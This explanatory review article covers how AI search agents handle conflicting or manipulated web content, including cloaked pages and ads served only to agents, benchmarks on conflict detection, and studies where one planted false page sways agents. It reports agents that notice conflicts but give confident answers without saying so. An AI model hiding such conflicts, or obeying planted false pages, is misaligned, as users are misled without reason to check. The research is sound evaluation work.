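Publishers also have legitimate reasons for giving agents their own pages. A normal web page contains a lot of layout and navigation code that a model doesn't need. Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* cites TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI companies, as saying that converting pages to Markdown, a simple text format, cuts the number of tokens by 90% on average. The Economist is trying this with marketing copy and sales material.

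Search Engine Journal's *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We’re Building For AI* sensibly distinguishes offering the same information in another format, which its author does not object to, from giving different information to different audiences, which the author sees as a problem.

Time magazine now sends approved AI agents Markdown versions of its pages, with advertisements that human readers of the same article don't get. It began sending the Markdown versions in mid-2026 and added the advertisements on 28 July. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) puts the number of approved agents at roughly 70. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* names Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute as the first buyers. The advertisements are lists of questions and answers about the brand, labelled as sponsored content.

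Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, checked this by requesting the same addresses while identifying himself as different browsers and bots. As Chrome, he got the ordinary page. As OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's bots, he got Markdown, and about a quarter of the pages had an advertisement, which came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the file. Google's and Bing's crawlers got the ordinary page, so an agent that relies on their indexes may read a different page from one that fetches directly. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, independently found the same arrangement that week.

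Lane reports no changes to the journalism. But one advertisement lists Ally first in its answer to the question of which online banks have no ATM fees. An agent could take that answer from a Time article, though human readers of the article would not see it. The label helps if it stays attached to the text, but Lane points out that many systems cut pages into pieces before a model reads them, and a piece from the middle of the advertisement would carry Time's name without the label. An agent that reads the label can tell that the text is an advertisement, but not that people get the page without the advertisement.

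Lane's first test wrongly suggested that Time refused several of these bots entirely. When he sent the same names from a different program, he received the pages. He concluded by elimination that the site was also checking the technical fingerprint of the connection, and that his first program had failed that check. Anyone who compares vantage points can be misled in the same way, because a difference may be a reaction to the tester's own software.

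Less than two weeks after the first report, Perplexity called such advertisements deceptive and confirmed that it was blocking them from influencing its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. Perplexity didn't explain how it was blocking them. The head of Mobian, the firm that produces the advertisements, replied that they give models current, sourced facts about brands. Perplexity's staff could read the news and compare the two pages, which a model usually can't do while answering a question.

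Sellers can also write for machines without making a separate page. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes a study of more than six million Etsy listings, which became easier for models to use after ChatGPT's release. Buyers and agents see the same listing in this case, so a buyer can check exactly what the agent read.

### How common such differences are

Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary websites give agents and people different facts. The surveys so far mostly count refusals and file formats.

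Sites often refuse automated visitors. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with a bot and an automated browser, both of which identified themselves as automated. Neither could read the home page on 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites and 43% for travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites. The merchants were publicly named clients of two payment processors, so they aren't a random sample of the web.

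Whether a site refuses a visitor also depends on the visitor's software. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found 798 sites that refused headless Chromium, a browser running without a visible window, but none of the three other browser set-ups in the study. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, crawled 2,000 popular sites and found that refusals of standard automation software rose after the first page. A modified version of the software largely avoided this rise. A survey that looks only at home pages will therefore miss much of the difference.

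A website that refuses an agent's request gives it no false facts, but the agent may then turn to a search snippet or a reseller's page. Those sources could easily show a hotel price or refund rule that differs from the one on the website.

Separate formats are rarer. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports that 3.9% of the 200,000 most visited domains served Markdown on request when scanned in April 2026. Mobian told Digiday that about 15% of brands run their own Markdown pages, but Mobian makes its money from such pages, and Digiday doesn't say which brands Mobian counted. Neither figure shows whether the Markdown gives different facts from the pages shown to people.

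A proper survey would fetch the same pages at the same moment under several identities and compare the facts in them rather than the raw text, because harmless details change between requests. Time's advertisements, for instance, carried a new tracking code whenever Lane fetched one. *A Whole New World* proposes a large-scale search for cloaking aimed at agents as future work. Such a search could still undercount the worst cases, since a site owner who wants to deceive agents can show a known survey crawler the ordinary page.

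## When conflicting pages are in front of a model, does it say that they conflict?

An agent with both versions in its context still has to handle the conflict. Researchers usually study this step by giving a model a fixed set of conflicting texts, so it doesn't have to find them. Such conflicts are common in ordinary search results. Liu, Ning and colleagues found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that up to 25% of questions with one clear answer can bring up conflicting pages on Google.

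### Detecting, reporting and choosing

Suppose a model has a listing from last year that gives the museum's closing time as 5 pm, and the museum's own page, which says that it has stayed open until 6 pm since June. A user asks when the museum closes, and the right answer is 6 pm. Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | Detected the conflict? | Reported it? | Chose the right time? |
|---|---|---|---|
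| "6 pm." | Unknown | No | Yes |
| "One page says 5 pm and another says 6 pm." | Yes | Yes | Made no choice |
| "5 pm. Another page says 6 pm, but that looks like a mistake." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "6 pm, since June. An older listing still says 5 pm." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first and last replies get the same accuracy score. The difference between them matters most when a model is wrong. Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions like this one and get 80 right, but the first never mentions a conflict and the second always does. Twenty of the first agent's users have a wrong closing time and no reason to check it, while the second agent's users know that there is another possible time.

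Mentioning every disagreement isn't ideal either, because it can make a settled fact look doubtful. A good test therefore needs a rule for which conflicts the model should mention.

### When a conflict deserves a mention

*DRAGged into Conflicts* proposes such a rule, in which each type of conflict calls for a different answer. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, is a standard set of 458 test questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently decided how each set of results disagreed, then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome.

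| Type | Questions | Answer it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer, without alternatives or doubts |
| Complementary information | 115 | All the compatible answers, combined |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | A neutral summary of the different views |
| Outdated information | 62 | The newest answer; older ones are optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | The reliable answer, without the false one |

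The rule for misinformation is debatable. It works for a wrong date on a fan page, but a user might well want to know that a ticket seller's page gives a false closing time.

When asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, a model replied that 258 had visited as of May 2022 and that other sources gave a figure of over 260. This reply fails because it presents an old figure as a disagreement between sources. A better reply gave 279 as of March 2024 and labelled the smaller numbers as older.

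Another question asks when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. It premiered on 4 April 2017, but one page gave 30 May, the date of the last episode. A model's reply gave both as release dates. An accuracy check that looks for the right date somewhere in the reply would pass it, but the user would not know which date was right.

The overall scores show the same gap. Given only the question and the search results, models followed the rule for the type of conflict in 59% to 68% of their replies. On the questions with a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of replies contained it. Models did worst on questions with conflicting opinions, where they typically gave one view or leaned heavily towards one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using its reasoning mode, followed the rule on only 36% of these questions.

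The researchers then asked models to name the type of conflict before answering, which raised the share of replies that followed the rule by 9 points on average. The share rose by 5.5 points when models gave the type and the answer in a single step, and by 24 points when they were told the correct type. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, naming the type first raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36% to 73%. Its score on questions without a conflict fell slightly, from 78% to 75%, perhaps because the instruction led it to find disagreements that weren't there.

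Models can't name the type of conflict very reliably, which limits the benefit. The best model in the original study was right 65% of the time, while always guessing "no conflict" would be right 35% of the time. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on 406 of the questions in October 2026 (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*). The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70% of the time, but letting it think for longer lowered this to 67%.

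They also repeated the test of the replies and got much higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the rule 88% of the time without help, compared with 66% in the original study. On conflicting opinions it scored 82%, compared with 36% originally, but the original score was for the reasoning mode and the new one was not. Naming the type of conflict first raised the score by 4 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, but did not raise it when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them.

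The results therefore depend heavily on the judge. In both studies, a language model graded the replies without seeing the search results, and its grades matched human ones about nine times in ten, so it is hard to know which study's findings are closer to the truth. *ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for contradictions among the underlying documents, which seems a better approach. The evidence that knowing the correct type helps is stronger, since the benefit appeared with every judge.

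### One false page among true ones

CONFLICTS has only five cases of misinformation, too few to show whether models detect a false page. Khatri and colleagues made more by taking 96 questions on which the search results agreed and rewriting one result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. They then asked models what type of conflict the results contained.

Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52% of the altered sets and 3% of the originals as misinformation. It labeled 28% of the altered sets as having no conflict. This tests detection fairly directly, since the model only had to classify about ten passages and didn't have to write an answer for a user.

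The researchers also tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each of a few fixed options instead of writing text. These models chose the misinformation option for 7% to 67% of the altered sets. But even when it wasn't their first choice, they tended to give it a higher probability if a set contained a false page. For ten of the 11 models, a randomly chosen altered set got a higher misinformation probability than a randomly chosen original set at least 75% of the time. The models evidently had some information about the false page that their answers didn't reflect.

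### Sorting pages by what they claim

To report a conflict fully, a model has to say which pages support which answer, and why. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* with ConfRAG, a benchmark of 1,814 real questions, each with an average of 9.58 web passages. For 57.2% of the questions, the passages explicitly contradict one another.

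One question is whether to avoid dairy when you have a cold. In the example, the first website recommends avoiding it, because a milk protein can increase mucus. The second and third disagree, and say that milk can soothe a sore throat and provide nutrition. Yuan and colleagues use three measures, each from 0 to 1:

- **Answer clustering** measures whether the model groups the pages correctly, with the first website on its own and the other two together.
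- **Answer coverage** measures whether the model gives both answers, "yes" and "no". A program looks for keywords in the model's text.
- **Reason coverage** measures whether the model gives the reasons for each answer, again by keywords. A reason counts only if the model also found the answer that it supports.

Clustering is scored by normalised mutual information, which is roughly how much the model's grouping reveals about the correct one. In small sets, one mistake can lower the score sharply. If a model put the first two dairy websites together and left the third alone, it would have misplaced only one page, but its score would fall from 1 to 0.27.

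The researchers tested seven models, none of them recent, and had five volunteers do the same task on 150 questions. Here are the results for four of the models and the volunteers. The last column shows how often a grouping used every page exactly once, as the instructions required.

| | Answer clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 76% |
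| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 43% |
| Volunteers | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 100% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models struggle mainly with reasoning about the conflict rather than following the required format. This is doubtful for clustering, because an invalid grouping scores 0 and the averages seem to include those zeros. If so, dividing GPT-4.1's average of 0.466 by the share of its groupings that were valid, 0.763, gives an average of about 0.61 for the valid ones, much closer to the volunteers' 0.69. The valid cases may have been easier, but a good part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the volunteers seems to come from listing a page twice or leaving one out.

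Coverage scores were low even for the volunteers, who found only half the answers by this measure, probably in part because the keyword search misses paraphrases. The comparison between models and people is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to the volunteers at giving the different answers but did much worse at giving the reasons behind them.

More viewpoints made the task harder. GPT-4.1's answer coverage fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four. Surprisingly, models did better on contradictory questions than on other questions, perhaps because clearly opposed pages are easier to separate than pages that differ slightly.

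ConfRAG doesn't test whether a model would detect a conflict unaided. The instructions gave each model the number of groups to make, and being told to sort five pages into two groups already reveals that the pages differ.

### Choosing the right answer

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether models reach the right answer. It has 254 questions for which a Google search brings up either a mixture of correct and misleading answers or no correct answer. The 111 hardest form a set called Seal-0. Five models, including GPT-4.1, had failed each of these in 10 to 15 attempts. The test is less controlled than CONFLICTS because OpenAI's models used ChatGPT's own search, while most others received Google results in the prompt.

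In the original tests, OpenAI's o4-mini got 4.5% of the Seal-0 questions right and o3 got 14.4%. GPT-5 later reached 43.2%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. For example, o3 scored 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high.

Scores have risen since then. LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard puts Kimi K2.5 first with 57.4%. Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0* (May 2026) lists 56.2% for Argus, a system of parallel agents, 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, *Glasseek* (2026) reported 50% for a small model trained for web research. In November, *Seer* (2026) raised the score of an agent based on the largest Qwen3.5 model from 31.5% to 40.5% by changing how the agent chose its next action. Wizwand lists 46.9% for the same Qwen model, so the software around a model can evidently shift its score by 15 points. None of these figures covers the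 strongest models of late 2026.

Some of the wrong answers have causes other than conflicting pages. On the full set of 254 questions, GPT-4.1 got 20.5% right with search, and only 48% when given just the pages that supported the correct answer. Many of the questions require counting, reading charts or telling similar events apart, which is hard even without a misleading page. Models also did slightly better when the search results conflicted than when the results were simply unhelpful (34.7% against 30% for o3).

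People find the questions hard too. Five researchers who hadn't written them each tried 50, with unlimited use of Google, and averaged 38.8%. Their average rose to 50.4% when they received five pages per question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. On the same questions, o3 scored 28%.

SealQA's automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that silently picks the right date gets the same mark as one that also explains why two other pages are wrong. Seal-0 scores have roughly quadrupled since o3, but we can't tell from them whether models now mention conflicts more often.

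### Noticing a conflict and keeping quiet

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used what agents wrote while working to try to tell whether those that left out a conflict had missed it or had noticed it without reporting it. In part of the study, agents did long research tasks and chose their own searches. The researchers picked questions on which the underlying model was confident but wrong, so an agent that found the truth would face a conflict. One judge read the intermediate steps for signs that the agent had recognised a conflict or a gap in its knowledge, and another read only the final answer. The researchers then calculated what share of the wrong final answers admitted any uncertainty.

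Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was good at recognising conflicts, with an F1 score of 90% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. But on MoNaCo, another research benchmark, it expressed doubt in only 13.9% of its wrong final answers. An agent running GPT-5 did so in 1.6%. Across agents and benchmarks, higher accuracy tended to go with fewer expressions of doubt in wrong answers.

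The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose to about 61% for both agents. That figure counts any expression of uncertainty, so not all of those answers identified the conflicting facts. With the instruction, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The models were evidently able to express doubt but mostly didn't by default. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may reward a confident guess, which might be right, over an admission of uncertainty, which earns no credit.

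*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap with conflicting instructions instead of conflicting documents. Researchers told models to adopt two incompatible personas. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether the two were compatible, but in only 22% when carrying out ordinary tasks. In another 36% of the ordinary-task responses, they mentioned some tension without saying that the instructions were incompatible, and in the remaining 42% they didn't mention any tension.

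The request can also discourage a model from mentioning a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) put two conflicting answers into a text of about 1,000 words, and models almost always gave one without mentioning the other. But the prompt asked for only a person's full name, so a model that noticed both names and followed the instruction would look the same as one that noticed only the first. Many agents face similar restrictions, for example when they have to enter a single closing time in a calendar.

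### Two versions from one site

In all the document tests above, the disagreement is between separate documents, usually from different websites. In CONFLICTS, each result comes with its address, title and, where available, publication date, so a model can prefer the museum's own page to a travel blog. If both closing times come from the museum's address, comparing the sources doesn't help the model choose between them.

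The types in CONFLICTS can still describe such a case. A change of hours would count as outdated information, separate hours for members as complementary information, and a typing error or a lie as misinformation. But a model would have to work out the type from two nearly identical texts.

When Khatri and colleagues removed all the publication dates from the search results, neither Gemini 3.8 Flash nor any of the decision models did significantly worse at naming the type of conflict. The models seem to recognise old information from its content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". A museum page with only "Open until 5 pm" on it contains no such phrase, and a model might make little use of each copy's date even if a fetch tool supplied it.

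The order in which a model reads two conflicting texts might influence which one it chooses. Amirshahi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, found that models checking factual claims were sensitive to the order of the documents and struggled to keep a stable verdict when the documents conflicted. An agent usually reads the search snippet before the page, regardless of which is correct.

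## Why does one false page mislead an agent that can find the true records?

An agent that runs its own searches decides how much to read before it answers. Suppose no page states the museum's current closing time, but an agent could work it out from the guards' shifts and the ticket desk's logs. It could do that or stop at an old listing that gives 5 pm. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, measures how often agents accept wrong, ready-made answers like this one.

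### One hundred questions, each with one false page

Each of the 100 tasks has one right answer. No document states it, so the agent has to derive it from records such as ledgers, rosters and audit logs. Two chains of records lead to the same answer, so an agent that misses one chain can use the other. The researchers wrote 1,650 of these records and mixed them with a fixed collection of background documents.

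Every agent does every task twice, with the same question, true records and search tool. In the clean condition, it searches the records and the background documents. In the noisy condition, the collection also contains one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer outright.

In one question, the agent must identify the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. Two chains of records lead to the correct answer, Brindle Components. The first combines a vendor directory, which lists Brindle Components as V-73 and Orison Fabrication as V-18, with records of certificate expiry dates, shipment owners, and scheduled and actual arrival times. The second uses payment accounts and factory gate records. The false document, a supplier review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication as the supplier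 that met both conditions.

An agent needs less evidence to rule out Orison than to show that Brindle is correct. A single late delivery or expired certificate from Orison would show that the review is wrong. To confirm Brindle, the agent must check Brindle's certificate and all three of its deliveries, and find grounds for excluding the other suppliers. A careful agent might therefore learn that the review is false well before it knows the right answer.

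### How often agents gave the false answer

The agents had one search tool, which returned five excerpts at a time, and they could use it up to 100 times. The benchmark's main measure is deference, which is how often an agent gave the planted answer in the noisy condition on tasks it got right in the clean one. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop in points | Deference |
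|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B solved few of the tasks even without the false page, so its small drop in accuracy doesn't show that it is robust. Among the other four models, accuracy without the false page did not reliably predict accuracy with it. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without the page, but MiMo lost almost all of its accuracy when the page was present.

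Ten of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer is the planted one. These tasks don't explain the result, because deference on the remaining tasks was at least 87% in one run of GPT-5.4.

A second agent framework, MiroFlow, also did worse, falling 48 points with GPT-5.4, from 70% to 22%. That was a single run with different search limits, so it doesn't show that MiroFlow is more robust. When the researchers replaced the search tool with a keyword-based one, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean condition and gave the planted answer on all 23 in the noisy one.

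### Two ways to reach the false answer

An agent may answer before it has found anything that contradicts the false page. Or it may find a contradiction and give the false answer anyway. *DRNoise* separates these cases with a short formula. Let r be the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. Let δ0 be the probability that it gives the false answer if it has found none, and δ1 the same probability if it has found one. The overall probability of the false answer is then

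d = (1 − r)δ0 + rδ1.

For example, an agent with r = 0.4, δ0 = 0.9 and δ1 = 0.25 gives the false answer with probability 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. If it always found a refutation, that probability would fall to 0.25. If it found no more refutations but always used the ones it found, the probability would fall only to 0.54. This agent would gain much more from longer searches than from better judgement, but the reverse could hold with other values.

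How large r is depends on when the agent stops. Suppose one of Orison's shipments was late. To find this out, the agent might need the directory entry linking Orison to its code, the record linking a shipment to that code, and the record of the arrival time. That makes three stages (m = 3). Suppose that each search completes one stage, and that before each search there is a probability s that the agent stops and accepts the review. It reaches the refutation only if it continues all three times, which has probability (1 − s)³. In general, the chance of a false answer is

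1 − (1 − s)^m.

With s = 0.2 and m = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%. With six stages it is 74%. Allowing more searches makes no difference, because an agent that has stopped doesn't use them.

The same agent could use every refutation it finds and have perfect accuracy in the clean condition, since in this model it stops early only after seeing a false claim. *DRNoise* proves that such an agent is possible, so neither a perfect clean score nor the presence of true records guarantees anything about accuracy in the noisy condition.

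A more general theorem in the paper allows for searches that turn up nothing useful. Suppose a search completes a stage with probability p. At each step, the agent stops with probability s, advances with probability (1 − s)p, or stays where it is. The chance that it advances before stopping is (1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p). With s = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The chance of completing three stages is then 8/27, about 30%, even with unlimited searches.

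The theorem guarantees that an agent will find the refutation at least that often if, at every point before the refutation, its probability of stopping is at most s and its probability of making progress is at least p. Meeting these limits on average isn't enough. The researchers didn't measure s, p or m for any real agent, so 49% is an illustration, not a prediction. The simple formula also sets δ1 to zero, which seems too generous given the agents' search logs.

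### What the agent had already found

The logs come from one run of GPT-5.4. The model got 81 tasks right in the clean condition and 12 in the noisy one, where it switched to the planted answer on 68 of those 81.

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false page was present, an average of 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete chain of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. This is consistent with stopping too soon, but missing part of a chain can't be the whole problem, because without the false page GPT-5.4 got at least 36 tasks right without a complete chain, perhaps by combining pieces of two chains.

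In the noisy condition, the agent retrieved the false page and at least one true record on every task. It also retrieved a complete chain on 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched, so at least 10 of the 16 noisy tasks with a complete chain ended in the false answer. The sample is small, and the logs record only which documents the agent retrieved, so an excerpt might have lacked the decisive line. Still, the result suggests that δ1 is large for an agent in the middle of a search.

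The researchers read three of the failures closely, choosing them to represent different situations:

- On a question about a code name, the agent searched twice, got the same five documents both times, and gave the planted answer. Nothing it had retrieved contradicted that answer. In the clean condition, it had searched four times and answered correctly.
- Another question asked for a branch office with, among other things, a battery that was online in June. The agent retrieved a record showing that the false page's branch had its battery under maintenance. It gave that branch anyway.
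- On a question like the one about Brindle and Orison, the agent had enough records by its seventh search to identify the right supplier, Palisade Coatings. It also had a record showing that a shipment from the planted supplier, Rook Machining, was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. Its ninth search returned that record again, and it still answered Rook Machining. In the clean condition, five searches had been enough.

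In the last of the three cases, the agent searched longer than it had without the false page, so early stopping can't fully explain the failures. The cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

### Telling the agent to check

The researchers also tried adding instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. One general instruction was to verify its answer against the documents and keep searching "rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". This raised noisy accuracy from 12 to 28 tasks out of 100 and lowered deference from 84% to 69%.

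A more specific instruction told the agent that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and that it should trust the underlying records if the two conflicted. Accuracy rose to 67% and deference fell to 20%. A stricter version that required the agent to cite at least two records did about equally well (64% and 21%).

The specific instructions describe the trap, so they show mainly that GPT-5.4 can use the records once it knows it should. The rule that records outrank summaries happens to be right on every task in this benchmark, but it could mislead an agent on the open web, for example if a museum has announced new hours but hasn't yet updated the guards' shifts.

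### Does the design favour the false page?

A fair criticism of *DRNoise* is that the false answer is in one sentence of one document, while the agent has to assemble the true answer from many. In most conflicts between versions of a website, each version states its answer plainly, such as 5 pm on one route and 6 pm on another.

The researchers tested this by replacing one of the two chains with a report that stated the true answer directly. GPT-5.4's noisy accuracy rose from 12 to 63, and the number of tasks on which it deferred fell from 68 to 29. The objection is therefore largely right, because more than half of the effect went away. But the deference rate was still 36%. A coin toss between the two reports would be wrong about half the time, so 36% isn't very good for an agent that could also consult the remaining chain.

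In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the original records for each task at once, so it didn't have to search. It got all 100 tasks right without the false page. With the false page added, it got 91 right and gave the planted answer on eight. Since it missed only nine tasks, it must have got right at least 59 of the 68 on which it had switched during its own search. So GPT-5.4 can nearly always answer correctly despite the false page when it doesn't have to find the records itself.

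That eight in 100 is far lower than the 10 or more in 16 among the searches that had retrieved a complete chain. The two groups of tasks differ, and the full set provided more evidence because it included both chains. Records may also be harder to weigh when they arrive a few at a time among irrelevant documents, after a ready-made answer has appeared. *DRNoise* doesn't test that explanation separately.

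### A synthetic web where other pages state the truth

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) studied the same question with a different design. They used a language model to generate four small artificial internets, each with 19 or 20 websites and its own invented events. Together these contained thousands of linked articles, and the researchers deliberately gave 43% of the sites low credibility. They removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587. Each agent answered every question ten times under each condition.

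In the adversarial condition, the agent's first search returned a false article as the top result. The rest of the web stayed the same, and the agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Tool calls without it | Tool calls with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.9 | 4.2 |
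| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never used the tools and got almost nothing right in either condition. GPT-4o made just over one tool call per question, so it probably answered mostly from titles and snippets.

The paper's worked example shows how this differs from *DRNoise*. The agent must find the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law. At least four independent articles directly state that it is $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and cites a study that doesn't exist. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

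Here the true articles outnumbered the false one, so the truth being indirect can't be the only reason agents fail. The false article was always the top result, and in this example it also dismissed the $2.5 million figure as widely misreported. A model that went on to read the true articles had therefore already seen a reason to discount them. The main results give only accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the additional errors repeated the planted claim.

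In a small check on 50 questions from one of the four worlds, people with the same tools did much better than the models, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur treat this as evidence that the questions are solvable rather than as a full comparison between people and models.

In both benchmarks, one false document caused a large drop in performance, and agents didn't search more when it appeared. GPT-5.4 searched less in *DRNoise*, and the number of tool calls hardly changed in the synthetic web. Some agents gave the false answer even after reading the truth. General advice to be careful doesn't prevent the failure, since Shah and Ozgur's prompt already told agents to be sceptical and compare several sources.

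Both sets of results come from models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the size of the effect may well be different now.

### Does the top result anchor the answer?

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents rely too heavily on whatever ranks first. Their experiment can't confirm this because the false article was always in the same place.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents at different positions in the search results of agents that write long research reports. The agents endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first, 65.5% when they were spread through the list, and 64.5% when they came last. Rank evidently made little difference in a list of about ten results.

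Timing mattered much more. The share was 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared in the last one, just before the agent wrote its report. This fits the idea that an agent sometimes drops a false claim after reading further, which it can't do if it finds the claim in its last search.

Position seems to matter in online shops. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of a simulated shop's results. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The position, or perhaps the sponsored slot itself, changed how agents judged the product as well as how often they opened its page. Unlike a factual question, a shopping choice may have several acceptable answers, so an agent has more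 reason to settle for an early one.

### Is stopping too early the explanation?

Other studies have also found that agents stop too soon. In a larger version of the *CAVEAT* shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort stopped on the first of 88 pages of results in all 50 attempts and never found the best product. In the smaller shop, however, more reasoning raised the share of best purchases from 51.7% to 90%. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that SeekBench found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases.

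But agents can also search for too long. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had silently stopped working and returned irrelevant text. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Otherwise, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of attempts. Left alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions, but when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

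An agent's decision to stop searching may depend on whether it has found something that looks like an answer, and only weakly on whether it has enough evidence. Such an agent would stop early when it finds a false summary and continue when its tool returns nothing that resembles an answer. This would explain both results better than simply saying that agents stop too early, though no single experiment has tested the two situations together.

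An agent can also stop searching before it opens the right page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna about facts that had changed after its training. Using its normal web search, the model answered without opening any page 53.6% of the time. In August 2026, for example, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

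Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The questions may have differed in difficulty, so the researchers also ran a more direct test on claims about sport. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page in its prompt, it endorsed none.

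Listing the right page more prominently may not be enough to correct an agent's error. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but two agents often didn't open it. The error in this study was the model's own earlier answer, which the researchers had placed in the conversation, rather than a false page. Showing the agents the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with showing them an uninformative passage. Even then, Nemotron reached its search limit without answering in 19 of 51 attempts.

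A model can also answer wrongly when the correct page is in its prompt. In the sports test, the small model Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the page this way, down from 16. To see why, Walters and colleagues used a prompt containing a note that named a football player's old club and a current page that named his new one. They then looked at how strongly the model favoured each club at each layer. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, it had typically favoured the new club in some of the later layers, then switched to the old club just before answering.

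## How do search agents respond as more of what they find is unreliable or manipulated?

A single false page is a mild test, because a search can return many. For example, a museum's old closing time can survive on a dozen travel sites, and a ticket seller may have planted a few more false pages. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested how agents behave as the share of bad results rises.

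A language model simulates the search engine, writing one document of about 100 words for each query. Three settings control these documents: trustworthiness (whether the source looks credible), relevance (whether it addresses the query) and factuality (whether its claims are true). Each setting is a probability, so at 50% factuality, each search has an even chance of returning a true document. True documents draw on evidence supplied with the questions, and false ones contain severe errors that the simulator makes up.

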